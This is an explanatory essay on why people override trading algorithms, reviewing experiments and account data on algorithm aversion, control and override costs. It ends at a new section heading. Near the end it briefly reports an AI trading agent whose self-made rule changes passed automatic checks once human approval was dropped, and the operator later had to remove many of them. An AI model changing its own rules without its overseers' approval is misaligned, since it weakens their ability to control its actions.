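If people misjudge an algorithm because they expect too much of it, seeing a longer record of its results might correct them. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 143 German students had to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. Each time, they could make their own prediction or leave it to a computer that they were told was right 70 percent of the time. They earned 50 cents for each correct prediction. Guessing was right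 about half the time, so always using the computer would earn €14 on average, compared with €10 for always guessing.

After each round, the students saw how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always using the computer. They used it for 25 percent of their predictions in the first five rounds and 51 percent in the last five. Nearly all of the increase came in the first 20 rounds, and after that the students still rejected the computer about half the time.

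Experience therefore seems to help, but only up to a point. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some students may have switched because they were tired of guessing. The result also looks like the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found, since these students used the algorithm more after watching it make mistakes. One likely reason is that they knew from the start to expect three wrong predictions in ten, so the mistakes gave them no cause for disappointment.

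Real trading models are much harder to learn about. By the same arithmetic as before, a computer that is right 70 percent of the time is two standard errors above a coin toss after 25 rounds, while a model that is right 55 percent of the time needs 400 trades to reach the same point. The model's owner also doesn't know its true accuracy in advance.

### Trust against self-confidence

Whether people use a model depends on how much they trust themselves as well as how much they trust the model. In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could leave the controls on automatic or work them by hand. They concluded that people take over when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the machine, and hand control back when their trust is greater. On this account, Maria might override her program because its losses have reduced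 her trust in it, or because she has become more confident in her own trading.

The 2015 experiments fit this account fairly well. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster. Most participants chose the model only if they had more confidence in it than in the human. When they were equally confident in both, most chose the human.

One of the experiments also shows that greater self-confidence alone can make people less likely to choose the model. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to meet a stricter standard. The easier target raised people's confidence in their own forecasts from 2.67 to 3.20 on a five-point scale and left their confidence in the model about the same. Participants with the easier target chose the model less often, although it was still the better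 forecaster.

Maria's account statement shows every losing trade the program made, but not the trades she only thought about making. Feddersen describes hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. After a sharp fall in the market, Maria may feel sure that she saw it coming, and unless she wrote down her forecast at the time, she has no record to check her memory against. Each loss can then lower her trust in the program and raise her confidence in herself.

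### How much should a loss count?

Losing trust after losses can also be perfectly sensible. Markets change, other traders copy a profitable rule until it stops paying, and software breaks. Maria can't see directly whether her program still works, so she has to judge partly by results. Bayes' rule shows how far they should move her:

New odds that the model is broken = old odds × (chance of these results if it is broken ÷ chance of these results if it works)

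Suppose a working model is right 55 percent of the time and a broken one is no better than a coin toss. Maria starts out thinking that there is a 10 percent chance that hers is broken, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then loses five times in a row. The chance of this is 0.5⁵ = 3.1 percent for a broken model and 0.45⁵ = 1.8 percent for a working one, so the results are 1.69 times as likely if the model is broken. The new odds are 1.69 to 9, or a probability of 16 percent. Other results would move her as follows:

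| Results | Chance that the model is broken, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 5 losses in a row | 16% |
| 10 losses in a row | 24% |
| 45 wins in 100 trades | 33% |
| 40 wins in 100 trades | 58% |

If Maria was content to let the model run last week, five straight losses give her little reason to switch it off today. Before the losses, she should have expected it to be right on 54.5 percent of future trades, allowing for the chance that it was broken. Now she should expect 54.2 percent.

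The answer changes if a broken model could be much worse than a coin toss, say right only 40 percent of the time. Five losses in a row then raise the chance that the model is broken from 10 to 32 percent, and its expected accuracy drops to about 50 percent. Maria would have good reason to stop and check it. The size of a loss can also be stronger evidence than the number of losses. She set her program so that an ordinary day moves her account by half a percent. A 5 percent loss in one day would therefore suggest either an extraordinary market or a mistake in the program.

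The result also depends on her starting estimate. If she chose her rule because it had the best past results of the 500 she tried, those results may have been luck, and 10 percent is too low a starting estimate. If she starts at 50 percent, five losses in a row raise it to 63 percent.

So trust should fall after losses, as the objection says, but usually only slightly after an ordinary losing run. People may lose too much trust or too little. Feddersen cites research by Kremer and colleagues in which forecasters overreacted to recent results in stable conditions and underreacted when conditions were changing. Owners who do the same with a trading model will give up on a sound one after ordinary bad luck and will be slow to notice when one has stopped working.

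## Why do people want the last word?

Suppose Maria's program has made money every month since she started it, and she still wants to be able to stop a trade. Disappointment with its record can't explain that. She may simply like having a say, think she can spot a bad trade, or fear she would regret letting one through. She may also have a good reason to want control, such as the money being hers.

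### A very small say is enough

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast high school students' percentile scores on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model that had the same facts. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and more accurate forecasts earned them a bigger bonus.

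In the first experiment, 288 people made 20 forecasts each and chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's. In the group that could not change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent in the group that could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent in the group that could completely overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts.

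A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

Cutting the limit on adjustments from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model, and on average people adjusted its forecasts by less than the limit allowed. Adjustments of up to 2 percentiles could also earn them almost nothing extra. Someone who moved every forecast in the right direction could cut the model's usual error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5 at best, and the bonus was 20 cents at either level of error. Some participants may have overestimated how much such small changes could help. Otherwise, they seem to have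 wanted some control and cared little about how much.

Having a say in the forecasts also seems to make people think better of the model. In a third experiment, some participants had to use the model unchanged for ten forecasts, while others could adjust it. The second group was more satisfied. When everyone then chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who hadn't. Part of this gap may exist because the people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own, so they never saw how bad theirs would have been.

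People want a say over another person's forecasts as well as a model's. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a previous participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose them by a similar amount in both cases, from 21 to 41 percent for the human's forecasts and from 46 to 69 percent for the model's. This fits the Swedish participants' reluctance to delegate to anyone.

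Limits did matter once people started making changes. In the last round of the third experiment, those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as the 18.2 of those who left it alone. Those who chose to adjust it without limit had an average error of 20.3. Maria's overrides are closer to unlimited adjustments, because a veto cuts her holding in the fund from half her account to nothing.

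### Do people think they can influence chance?

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would feel it in games of pure chance that had features of games of skill, such as a rival, a choice, familiar materials or active participation. In her best-known experiment, office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket with a football player's picture on it. Some chose their ticket, and others were given one. According to Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, those who chose wanted $8.67 to sell their ticket back and those who didn't wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

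If choosing a ticket makes it feel luckier, choosing a trade might make it feel safer, which would explain why people override trading models. But a high selling price doesn't prove that people thought their ticket was more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the choosers may have liked the player on the card, or expected to regret selling a winning ticket more if they had picked it themselves.

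They looked for the illusion in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and hardly ever found it. In one, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of theirs. On a nine-point scale, those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In the final experiment, a computer hid a dollar at random in one of three boxes. Of the people who picked a box, 19 percent gave the boxes unequal odds, compared with 36 percent of those who were given one. Monson and colleagues repeated this test with 3,064 people, and the figure was 22 percent in both groups.

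Taking a more active part doesn't seem to create the illusion either, at least when money is at stake. In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) used a game in which players could earn more by taking more risk. Some players rolled the dice that decided the outcome, but they took no more risk than the others and didn't rate their chances higher. Many people enjoy taking part, but few will pay to do so when they know it makes no difference. In an experiment that Filippin and Crosetto cite, 68 percent of people wanted to roll the die themselves when it was free, but only 9 percent did when it cost them 5 percent of their money.

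Professional traders provide the main evidence on the other side. In *Trading on illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003) tested 107 people working in London at four investment banks. The group included 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers, according to the blog of the investment firm Alpha Architect (2014). In the task, as described in a column quoted on the blog Daily Speculations, the traders typed on a keyboard while a chart moved across the screen, and then said how much influence their typing had had. Some realised it had none, but others felt sure they had been in control. Those with a stronger illusion of control received worse performance ratings from their managers and lower pay.

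The two sets of results are compatible, because the lottery players knew that every option had equal odds, while the traders had to work out for themselves whether the keys did anything. Maria is in the traders' position, since nobody tells her what her vetoes achieve. But the London study found a correlation, which can't show that the illusion made anyone trade worse, and its traders had no model to override. The study suggests that some people tend to overrate their influence on a market, and that they are probably not the best people to hold an override.

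### Skill, and control for its own sake

Maria may know that she can't influence the market and still believe she predicts it better than her program does. The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that this kind of overconfidence makes people refuse a model, but the Swedish experiment didn't.

Some people keep control even when they think somebody else would do better. A researcher can detect this by offering them a bet. Suppose Maria can bet on either herself or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. She puts her own chance at 60 percent and her partner's at 65 percent. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up 5 points out of 65, or about 8 percent of her expected winnings, by her own estimate. Overconfidence can't explain the choice, because her 60 percent estimate already includes any overconfidence.

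The encyclopedia entry *Control premium* describes an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014). Given their beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves in 56 percent of decisions, but they did so in 65 percent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) also found that people delegate too little, whether they stand to gain or lose.

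Hardly anyone would pay to roll a die, but these people paid for control, probably because a quiz answer depends on what a person knows. If so, people value using their own judgement more than they value a ritual like rolling the die themselves, and picking trades feels much more like answering a quiz than rolling a die.

### Betrayal, regret and blame

*What you don't know won't hurt you*, a laboratory study, describes betrayal aversion as a tendency to avoid a risk more when a person, rather than nature, decides the outcome. This tendency could make people want a veto over whoever manages their money. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, an experiment with a simulated financial market, participants faced the same risk of betrayal from a human adviser as from an algorithm. Betrayal aversion made them less willing to delegate to the human, which reduced their earnings by 20 percent, but it had no such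 effect with the algorithm. On this evidence, betrayal aversion is a reason to prefer a model, unless users come to think of a trading program as the agent of the company that built it.

Regret is harder to establish as a reason. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered them a small payment to swap for another ticket. Fewer than half agreed, though more than 90 percent accepted the same offer for a pen. The researchers ruled out the possibility that students thought their own ticket was more likely to win. They concluded that the students wanted to avoid the regret of giving away a ticket that later won.

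In trading, this can make an override more or less likely. Klusowski and colleagues note that people expect to regret active decisions more than passive ones. If Maria's program makes every trade that she doesn't veto, the veto is the active decision, and she will feel worst about blocking a trade that would have made money. If the program needs her approval, approving is the active decision, and she will feel worst about approving a trade that loses money. Fear of regret should therefore make her interfere less under the first arrangement and more under the second. This is an inference from findings about lottery tickets, but it suggests that people who insist on approving every trade will block more trades than they intended.

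At work, people can be blamed for a loss as well as regret it. Willman, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2002) interviewed traders and managers at four investment banks for *Traders, managers and loss aversion in investment banking* and concluded that the managers concentrated on avoiding losses rather than making gains. A manager with that outlook has a reason to cut a sound model's positions after a bad week, because she will have to explain another loss but probably not a missed profit.

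Fear of blame can also discourage people from overriding a model. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong. An employee who overrules the model and loses money can't blame the loss on the model.

### Trading for pleasure and trading to look busy

Economists have trouble explaining why people trade as much as they do. *Noise trading and the management of operational risk* (Willman, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 2006) reviews the proposed explanations, including the economist Fischer Black's 1986 suggestion that perhaps some people just like to trade. A retired senior trader gave the Independent a similar reason. "Trading is fun. Ultimately, that's why we do it," he said, as Moore (2008) reports in *Trading psychology*.

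After studying 118 traders at four investment banks, Willman and colleagues argue that some trades with no obvious profit still have a purpose. A trade can show how others in the market respond, teach the trader something, or maintain a useful relationship. They also discuss an argument by the economists Dow and Gorton that professionals find it hard to justify doing nothing, even when that is best, because they are paid to trade.

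A model can take away the fun of trading, the learning and the appearance of work. Maria's 200-day rule may leave her with nothing to do for months, and overriding it is then her only way to take part. She might override it more in quiet periods than in dangerous ones, though none of these studies tested that.

### What control is worth

Most of the evidence so far shows that people want control, but not how much they would give up for it. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested how people weigh control against results. In the first of its three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each promised a return of 3 or 21 percent, and each would either invest automatically or wait for the participant's approval. Each participant saw one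 combination and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

The second experiment gave 210 people £1 to invest, so that their choice had real consequences. In the third, another 210 people imagined that an expert or an algorithm would pick them a romantic date, and the benefit was a more accurate match (95 percent instead of 75). The table shows how much of the variation in preferences each factor explained:

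| Experiment | Algorithm's benefits | Control over algorithm | Expert's benefits | Control over expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imaginary money | 25.5% | 1.4% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| Investing, £1 | 24.8% | 0.5% | 21.4% | under 0.1% |
| Dating | 10.1% | 14.8% | 7.5% | 13.3% |

People cared more about control than accuracy in dating, but in investing they cared overwhelmingly about the return. When they invested real money, the effect of control was too small to detect.

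Control may still be worth more to investors than the table suggests, because the difference in returns was so large. In the first experiment, raising the algorithm's return by 18 percentage points moved preferences towards it by 2.4 points on the seven-point scale, and giving the participant the final say moved them by 0.5. If every extra point of return counts equally, the final say was worth almost 4 percentage points of return. This conversion is rough, but 4 points is more than the lead systematic macro funds had over discretionary ones in the data Harvey and colleagues studied. An experiment like this could therefore make control look unimportant even if people would give up a realistic advantage in returns to keep it.

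The choice in Schaap and colleagues' study also differed from the one in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, where control mattered a great deal. Schaap and colleagues' participants could choose only among other decision-makers and were told exactly what each would earn. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people forecasting test scores could refuse the model and rely on themselves, and nobody told them how much better it was than they were. Maria can always trade for herself, and her program's advantage is uncertain, so her position is closer to theirs.

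### Good reasons to keep control

Maria bears her program's losses, even if she might later recover money from its maker, so she has every right to decide how much to risk. One override that works well for this is reducing the amount the program manages. If she leaves only $50,000 of her $100,000 with the program and it loses a fifth of what it manages, she loses $10,000 instead of $20,000. Vetoing single trades is less reliable and can even increase her risk. If the program tries to sell as the market falls and she stops it, she keeps an investment that she should have sold under her own rule.

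A professional must answer to clients and superiors, who won't accept "the program did it" as an explanation. It would be unfair to hold a fund manager responsible for a model she has no power to stop. She needs that power but doesn't need to use it often. If she overrides the model mainly to have something to tell a client, she puts the explanation ahead of the returns the client is paying for.

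The model's maker may also have interests of its own. Suppose a company receives 0.1 percent of the value of every trade its program makes. If the program sells and rebuys an entire $100,000 account every month, its 24 trades a year cost the user $2,400, whether or not they were a good idea. Distrust would be sensible, and the Swedish participants likewise delegated less to a professional with no stake in their results. But a veto is a poor defence, because the user can't tell from a single trade whether it was made for the commission. The user would do better to limit how often the program trades, or find another program.

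An opaque model raises a similar problem. Maria can check her own program by comparing two numbers, the price and the average. If a program has learned its rules from thousands of past prices, she may have no way to tell a clever trade from a software fault. She has good reason to limit how much money it can trade and to keep a kill switch, but a veto won't help her check a trade she can't understand. Being able to see inside a model doesn't guarantee better vetoes either. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes staff who sometimes overruled an algorithm because they understood how it worked, and who more readily accepted an opaque one that their peers had developed and tested.

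### What a veto seems to achieve

Even a tiny override can satisfy people's wish for a say, as the 2-percentile limit showed. People also want better results, and a veto can seem to deliver them when it doesn't. Suppose a model is right on 55 percent of its trades, and its wins and losses are the same size. Maria vetoes 20 of its next 100 trades but can't tell which ones will lose. On average, 11 of those 20 would have made money and 9 would have lost it. She can point to the nine losses she avoided, but overall her vetoes cost her the profit on two trades. To gain anything, she would have to veto more losing trades than winning ones, when only 45 percent of the model's trades lose.

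## What happens to results when people can override the model?

In the most direct test so far, people overrode a good algorithm almost twice as often as one that did nothing, and lost nearly half of the improvement it would have brought. Records from real brokerage accounts also suggest, though less conclusively, that trading at their own discretion costs investors money. In one experiment, however, people who traded by hand alongside their programs made higher profits.

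### A three-week market in Pisa

Gaudeul and Giannetti tested this directly in the summer of 2020. Their 409 participants, most of them students at the University of Pisa, traded three invented stocks on their phones or computers while going about their normal lives. A new round began every eight hours for three weeks. Participants started each week with 50 units of play money in cash and one share of each stock, worth 100 units apiece. They could own at most one share of each stock, so in each round they decided only whether to own each one. At the end, participants received the value of their portfolio in one randomly chosen week, at €0.04 per unit.

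In each round, a stock was in either a good or a bad state, and participants couldn't see which. A stock in a good state had a 70 percent chance of rising in the next round, and one in a bad state had a 30 percent chance. Prices moved by 5, 10 or 15 units. Between rounds, each stock had a 20 percent chance of switching to the other state. Participants knew all these probabilities.

Because states tend to last, a stock that has just risen is probably in a good state. The best strategy is nearly always to own what has just risen and sell what has just fallen, which goes against the disposition effect. The one exception is a stock that reverses once after moving the same way at least four times in a row, because the earlier moves still outweigh the reversal.

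Even this strategy is often wrong. As in the Mannheim experiment, one good result raises the chance of a good stock from 50 to 70 percent. But here the state can switch, so the chance that it will be good next time is only 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The chance of another rise is then:

0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.548

By the same reasoning, a stock that has just fallen has a 54.8 percent chance of falling again, so Gaudeul and Giannetti put the best strategy's success rate at 54.8 percent. Never trading succeeds half the time, and always doing the opposite of the best strategy succeeds 45.2 percent of the time.

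The average gain from the best strategy was also small compared with the effect of chance. A share that had just risen gained an average of (0.548 − 0.452) × 10 = 0.96 units in the next round. Someone who followed the best strategy would own about half the stocks at any time and gain roughly 29 units in a week, or €1.15. Chance typically moved the week's result by about twice that much, so participants could learn very little from one week about how good a strategy was.

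Participants traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose how to trade in the third. The order of the first two weeks varied between participants. Each person had one of four versions of the algorithm, which was either optimal (following the best strategy) or passive (leaving the person's holdings unchanged), and either binding or open to override. All four versions acted only in every second round, so even people with a binding algorithm made half their decisions themselves.

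### What the overrides cost

The fairest comparison uses the first week, when some participants had an algorithm and others had not yet encountered one. Those trading alone scored 0.088 on the disposition measure (the share of gains they sold minus the share of losses). In this market a lower score is better, and the best strategy averages about −0.5. The table shows how much each version of the algorithm changed the score and what share of participants chose to keep that version for the third week.

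| Version | Change in disposition measure | Algorithm's decisions that users overrode | Kept it for the third week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, binding | −0.409 | – | 39.6% |
| Optimal, overridable | −0.217 | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Passive, binding | −0.100 | – | 27.4% |
| Passive, overridable | −0.109 | 12.0% | 37.0% |

(Readers who check the paper will find one table that lists these changes as if they were the scores themselves. The average beside them, −0.116, fits only if they are changes.)

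Being able to override the optimal algorithm cut the improvement from 0.409 to 0.217, or by 47 percent. Being able to override the passive algorithm made no clear difference. People who understood the market would have overridden the passive algorithm often and the optimal one never. The participants did the opposite, probably because the optimal algorithm kept making trades they disliked, such as selling a stock at a loss.

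A second measure shows how overriding about a fifth of the algorithm's decisions could do so much damage. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored each decision +1 if it matched the best strategy and −1 if it didn't. People with the binding optimal algorithm averaged 0.554, and those who could override it averaged 0.320, a difference of 0.234. The algorithm made about half of all decisions, and users overrode 21.9 percent of those. Because there were only two choices, each override turned a +1 into a −1. Overrides therefore lowered the average score by about 0.5 × 0.219 × 2 = 0.219, which is nearly the whole difference.

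Still, people who could override the optimal algorithm did much better than people trading alone. They accepted most of its decisions, which gave them chances to avoid their usual mistakes.

### Who kept the algorithm

Only 36.7 percent of participants chose to use their algorithm in the third week. An earlier version of the paper, Gaudeul and Giannetti's *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (2021), reports that 68 percent had earned more in the week with the algorithm than in the week without it. A single week's earnings depended heavily on luck, so that result alone doesn't make the refusals foolish. But participants also knew the price rules, so they could have worked out that the optimal algorithm would trade better than they would.

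Many participants seem to have based their choice on how lucky they had been when trading alone. The algorithm was chosen by 46 percent of the least successful quarter, who had averaged 43 percent correct decisions on their own, but by only 31 percent of the most successful quarter, who had averaged 59 percent. A week contained 63 decisions (21 rounds with three stocks). If every decision had been a coin toss, the bottom quarter would have averaged about 42 percent and the top quarter about 58 percent, very close to the actual figures. Skill played some part, because people who traded closer to the best strategy were right more often, but much of the success that put people off the algorithm must have been luck.

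Participants were also more likely to keep the algorithm when it had been lucky. It got 42 percent of its decisions right for the quarter of participants for whom it did worst, and 25 percent of them kept it. It got 66 percent right for the quarter for whom it did best, and 41 percent of them kept it. The optimal algorithm followed the same rule for everyone who had it, so most of this variation in its success was due to chance.

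People who needed the algorithm more were somewhat less likely to choose it. About 32 percent of the half with the stronger disposition effect chose it, compared with about 40 percent of the other half. General overconfidence doesn't seem to be the reason. In the 2021 version, only 19 percent of participants thought they had done better than average, and those who thought so were no less likely to choose the algorithm.

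Gaudeul and Giannetti asked people for their main reason for accepting or refusing the algorithm. Of those who refused, 40 percent said they liked to keep control, 25 percent thought the algorithm made their results worse, and 18 percent said they had fun trading. Of those who accepted, 48 percent thought it improved their results, 31 percent said it freed their mind or their time, and only 5 percent said it stopped them from making trades they shouldn't make. Very few people saw the algorithm as a form of precommitment, although that was its most useful feature in this market.

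### Does wider use make up for the lost benefit?

An algorithm that nobody uses helps nobody, so a weaker version could do more good overall if enough extra people accepted it. A simple way to compare two versions is to multiply the share of people who adopt each one by the improvement it brings:

Optimal, binding: 0.396 × 0.409 = 0.162

Optimal, overridable: 0.434 × 0.217 = 0.094

By this calculation, offering the override reduces the total benefit by 42 percent. To match the binding version, the overridable version would need an adoption rate of about 75 percent (0.162 ÷ 0.217). The right to override would have to multiply adoption by 1.9, but in Pisa it multiplied adoption by only 1.1. In the test-score experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles multiplied its use by 2.4 in one case and 1.5 in another. An override could therefore increase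 the total benefit where people strongly resist a binding model.

The calculation assumes that people who refuse the algorithm get no benefit, and that those who choose one gain as much as people who were given one in the first week. People who choose an overridable algorithm may gain more than that because they trust it and leave it alone, or less because they chose it in order to interfere. The disposition measure also has to stand in for results, which is reasonable in this market but less so in a real one. The difference in adoption of the optimal algorithm, 38 of 96 people against 43 of 99, could easily be chance.

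Other figures from the experiment show a smaller difference between the binding and overridable algorithms. In Gaudeul and Giannetti's 2021 version, the disposition measure fell from the first week to the second by 0.482 among participants who had the optimal algorithm in binding form in the second week, and by 0.382 among those who had it in overridable form. In these groups, 41.2 percent adopted the binding algorithm and 50.0 percent the overridable one. Multiplying each fall by the adoption rate gives 0.199 for the binding algorithm and 0.191 for the overridable one, which are nearly equal. These before-and-after comparisons may include some learning, but they suggest that the 42 percent loss is at the high end.

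The 2021 version also examines the third week. Holding adoption constant, the disposition measure was 0.083 higher among people who could override their algorithm, whether optimal or passive, than among people with a binding one. Overall, about 40 percent of people adopted an algorithm they could override, compared with 33 percent for a binding one. Adoption was associated with a measure 0.195 lower, so the 7 extra percentage points of adoption would offset only about 0.014 of the 0.083 difference. People chose whether to adopt, so this comparison is rougher than the first-week one, but it again favours the binding version.

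The choice is simpler for one person than for a company designing a product. If Maria would use the program either way, she does better without the override. If she would refuse to use it without one, she is better off with the override because she would get about half of the benefit instead of none. This assumes that the program is sound. The Pisa algorithm could never break or face market conditions it wasn't built for, so an override had no chance to prove useful.

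### Clients who edited a winning list

The best-known figures from real accounts come from Joel Greenblatt, an American fund manager who had published a formula that ranks companies by how cheap their shares are and how profitably they use their capital. His firm offered small investors two kinds of account. Automatic accounts bought top-ranked stocks at fixed intervals. In self-managed accounts, clients picked stocks from the same list and decided when to trade. The firm encouraged them to own at least 20 stocks and reminded them to trade on schedule.

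Greenblatt (2012), in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, compared the first two years of results, after all expenses:

| | Return over two years | Value of $100,000 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic accounts | 84.1% | $184,100 |
| Self-managed accounts | 59.4% | $159,400 |
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | 62.7% | $162,700 |

The self-managed clients started with a list of stocks that beat the market but ended up slightly behind it. Greenblatt saw four patterns in their behavior. Many avoided stocks that were cheap because of well-known bad news, and so missed many of the biggest winners. Many got discouraged when the formula trailed the market for a while, so they sold stocks without replacing them or stopped updating their accounts. They did the same after their accounts fell in value, even if the market had fallen further. Many also bought more after a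 period of good returns.

Only the first of these patterns is about choosing stocks. The other three are about how much money to leave in the strategy and when, so a client could fall into any of them while agreeing with every stock on the list. Greenblatt adds that the best self-managed account belonged to a client who bought stocks from the list at the start and then did nothing for two years. However, one account is weak evidence, and this one may have done well because of a few lucky early choices.

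The comparison has serious weaknesses. Over 90 percent of clients chose the automatic account, and the few who chose to manage their own may have differed from the rest in other ways. Greenblatt also sold the automatic accounts, so he had an interest in showing that they did better. He doesn't report the number of accounts, the spread of their results, or how much each of the four patterns cost.

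The rising market also affected the comparison. A client who bought the same stocks as the automatic accounts but kept 29 percent of the money in cash that earned nothing would have made a return of about 60 percent (0.71 × 84.1). That accounts for almost the whole gap without any bad stock choices. In a falling market, the same client would have done better than the automatic accounts. The figures are good evidence that these clients lost money by departing from the plan in those two years, but they don't show how much people usually lose this way.

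### Switching off after a bad month

The cost of Greenblatt's third pattern, backing out after a fall, is easy to calculate if each month's return is independent of the last. The version of Maria's program with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and an average return of 10 percentage points a year above cash loses money in about 39 percent of months. Suppose Maria switches it off after every losing month, follows its results on paper, and switches it back on after a month in which it would have made money.

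She now has money in the program only in months that follow a winning month, which is 61.4 percent of the time. Because the returns are independent, the months she misses are on average just as good as the ones she catches. Her average return is:

0.614 × 10 = 6.1 percentage points a year above cash

Her volatility falls by less, to 10 × √0.614 = 7.8 percent a year. Her Sharpe ratio is therefore 6.1 ÷ 7.8, or about 0.78. She also leaves and re-enters the market nearly three times a year, and pays trading costs each time.

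If Maria only wants less risk, she would do better to put less money in the program. With 61 percent of her money in it all the time and the rest in cash, her average return would be the same 6.1 points, but her volatility would be 6.1 percent instead of 7.8, and her Sharpe ratio would still be 1.

The cost depends on how long she stays out. If she always returns after exactly one month, however the program performed, she is invested 72 percent of the time and earns about 7.2 points. She earns less if she waits for a good month before returning, because several bad months in a row can keep her out longer, and she misses the good month that brings her back.

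Pausing after a losing month would raise her return only if the program's average result after such months were worse than cash. Losing months would have to cluster strongly to turn an average gain of 0.83 points a month into a loss. Prices in the Pisa experiment did follow such a pattern, and selling a stock after a fall was usually right. But the optimal algorithm already accounted for the pattern, so its users had nothing to gain by adding their own rule.

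### When the client approves every trade

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) studied clients with even more control than the people in Pisa. An Indian brokerage firm gave its clients a robo-adviser that took the stocks they owned and up to 15 others, and used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the best Sharpe ratio. It then listed the trades needed to reach that mix. It placed no trades until the client approved, but one click placed them all.

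Before using the tool, clients sold their gains at a rate about 2 percentage points higher than their losses. After they started using it, the gap fell by 30 percent, to about 1.4 points. They also became a little less likely to buy stocks that had just risen, and much less likely to single out their best performers for sale. The advice weakened some expensive habits but didn't remove them, even though clients were free to ignore it.

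Clients who try a new tool may be about to change their habits anyway. To deal with this, D'Acunto and colleagues used days on which the firm's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients the advisers called but couldn't reach. The disposition measure fell by 0.8 points more among the users. This is better evidence than the before-and-after comparison, but it isn't a true experiment, because some of the clients who missed the call would have declined to use the tool.

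The effect on returns depended on how many stocks clients owned at the start. Those with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who already owned more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns didn't improve. The tool may have mainly given them new ideas for trades. The phone comparison also showed better portfolio returns on average, but it didn't confirm the reduction in risk.

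The typical client used the tool only once, so the lower disposition effect could come from the trades the tool proposed or from clients learning to trade better on their own. The data don't separate the two. In Pisa, people's own decisions were no better in the week when they had an algorithm's help, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the algorithm's trades. If so, a client who tries such a tool once and then goes back to picking stocks will probably keep little of that benefit.

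Every client in the Indian study had to approve every trade, so there was no comparison group that had to follow the tool. The study shows that people can benefit from a model while keeping full control, but not how much more they would have gained by giving some of it up.

### Evidence in favour of stepping in

In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, human involvement was associated with higher profits. Students in Melbourne traded with one another in an experimental market of a type that often produces price bubbles. They could trade by hand, use simple trading programs, or do both. In some sessions they could stop or replace a program at any time. In others they could not stop a program once it was running, and in a third set they also paid a penalty for taking too long to start one.

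People who used programs earned no more on average than people who didn't, although those who also traded by hand did. Binding people to their programs didn't calm the market, although Asparouhova and colleagues had expected it to. In all the sessions with programs, bubbles were as large and frequent as in sessions where everyone traded by hand.

The result is a reason not to treat Pisa as the general case. The Pisa algorithm was the best possible trader in its market, so any override was a mistake. In Melbourne, participants picked their own programs without knowing how others would trade, and a program that made sense at the start could become a bad choice as prices moved. A participant who noticed could correct for this by trading by hand. But participants also chose whether to combine manual trading with a program, and the better traders may have been more likely to do so. Trading by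 hand alongside a program also differs from overriding it, because the program may keep trading as before.

People who run AI trading agents face a situation closer to Melbourne's, because nobody can tell them what the best strategy is. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such agent, which traded pretend money at real market prices. Every night it reviewed its day and proposed changes to its own trading rules. For two and a half weeks, each change needed the human operator's approval. The operator approved four changes and vetoed two, both because of a disagreement about the market.

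For the next five weeks, changes took effect without approval as long as they passed automatic checks. The agent made 56 changes, and the checks stopped none of them. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically about eight days after they appeared. Approval in advance had kept unwanted rules out altogether, but now they could affect trades for a week or more before being removed. Zhang evaluated how the system operated but did not compare its returns, so nobody knows whether the account did better or worse without the 11 rules.

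## How do professional traders keep from interfering with their own models?

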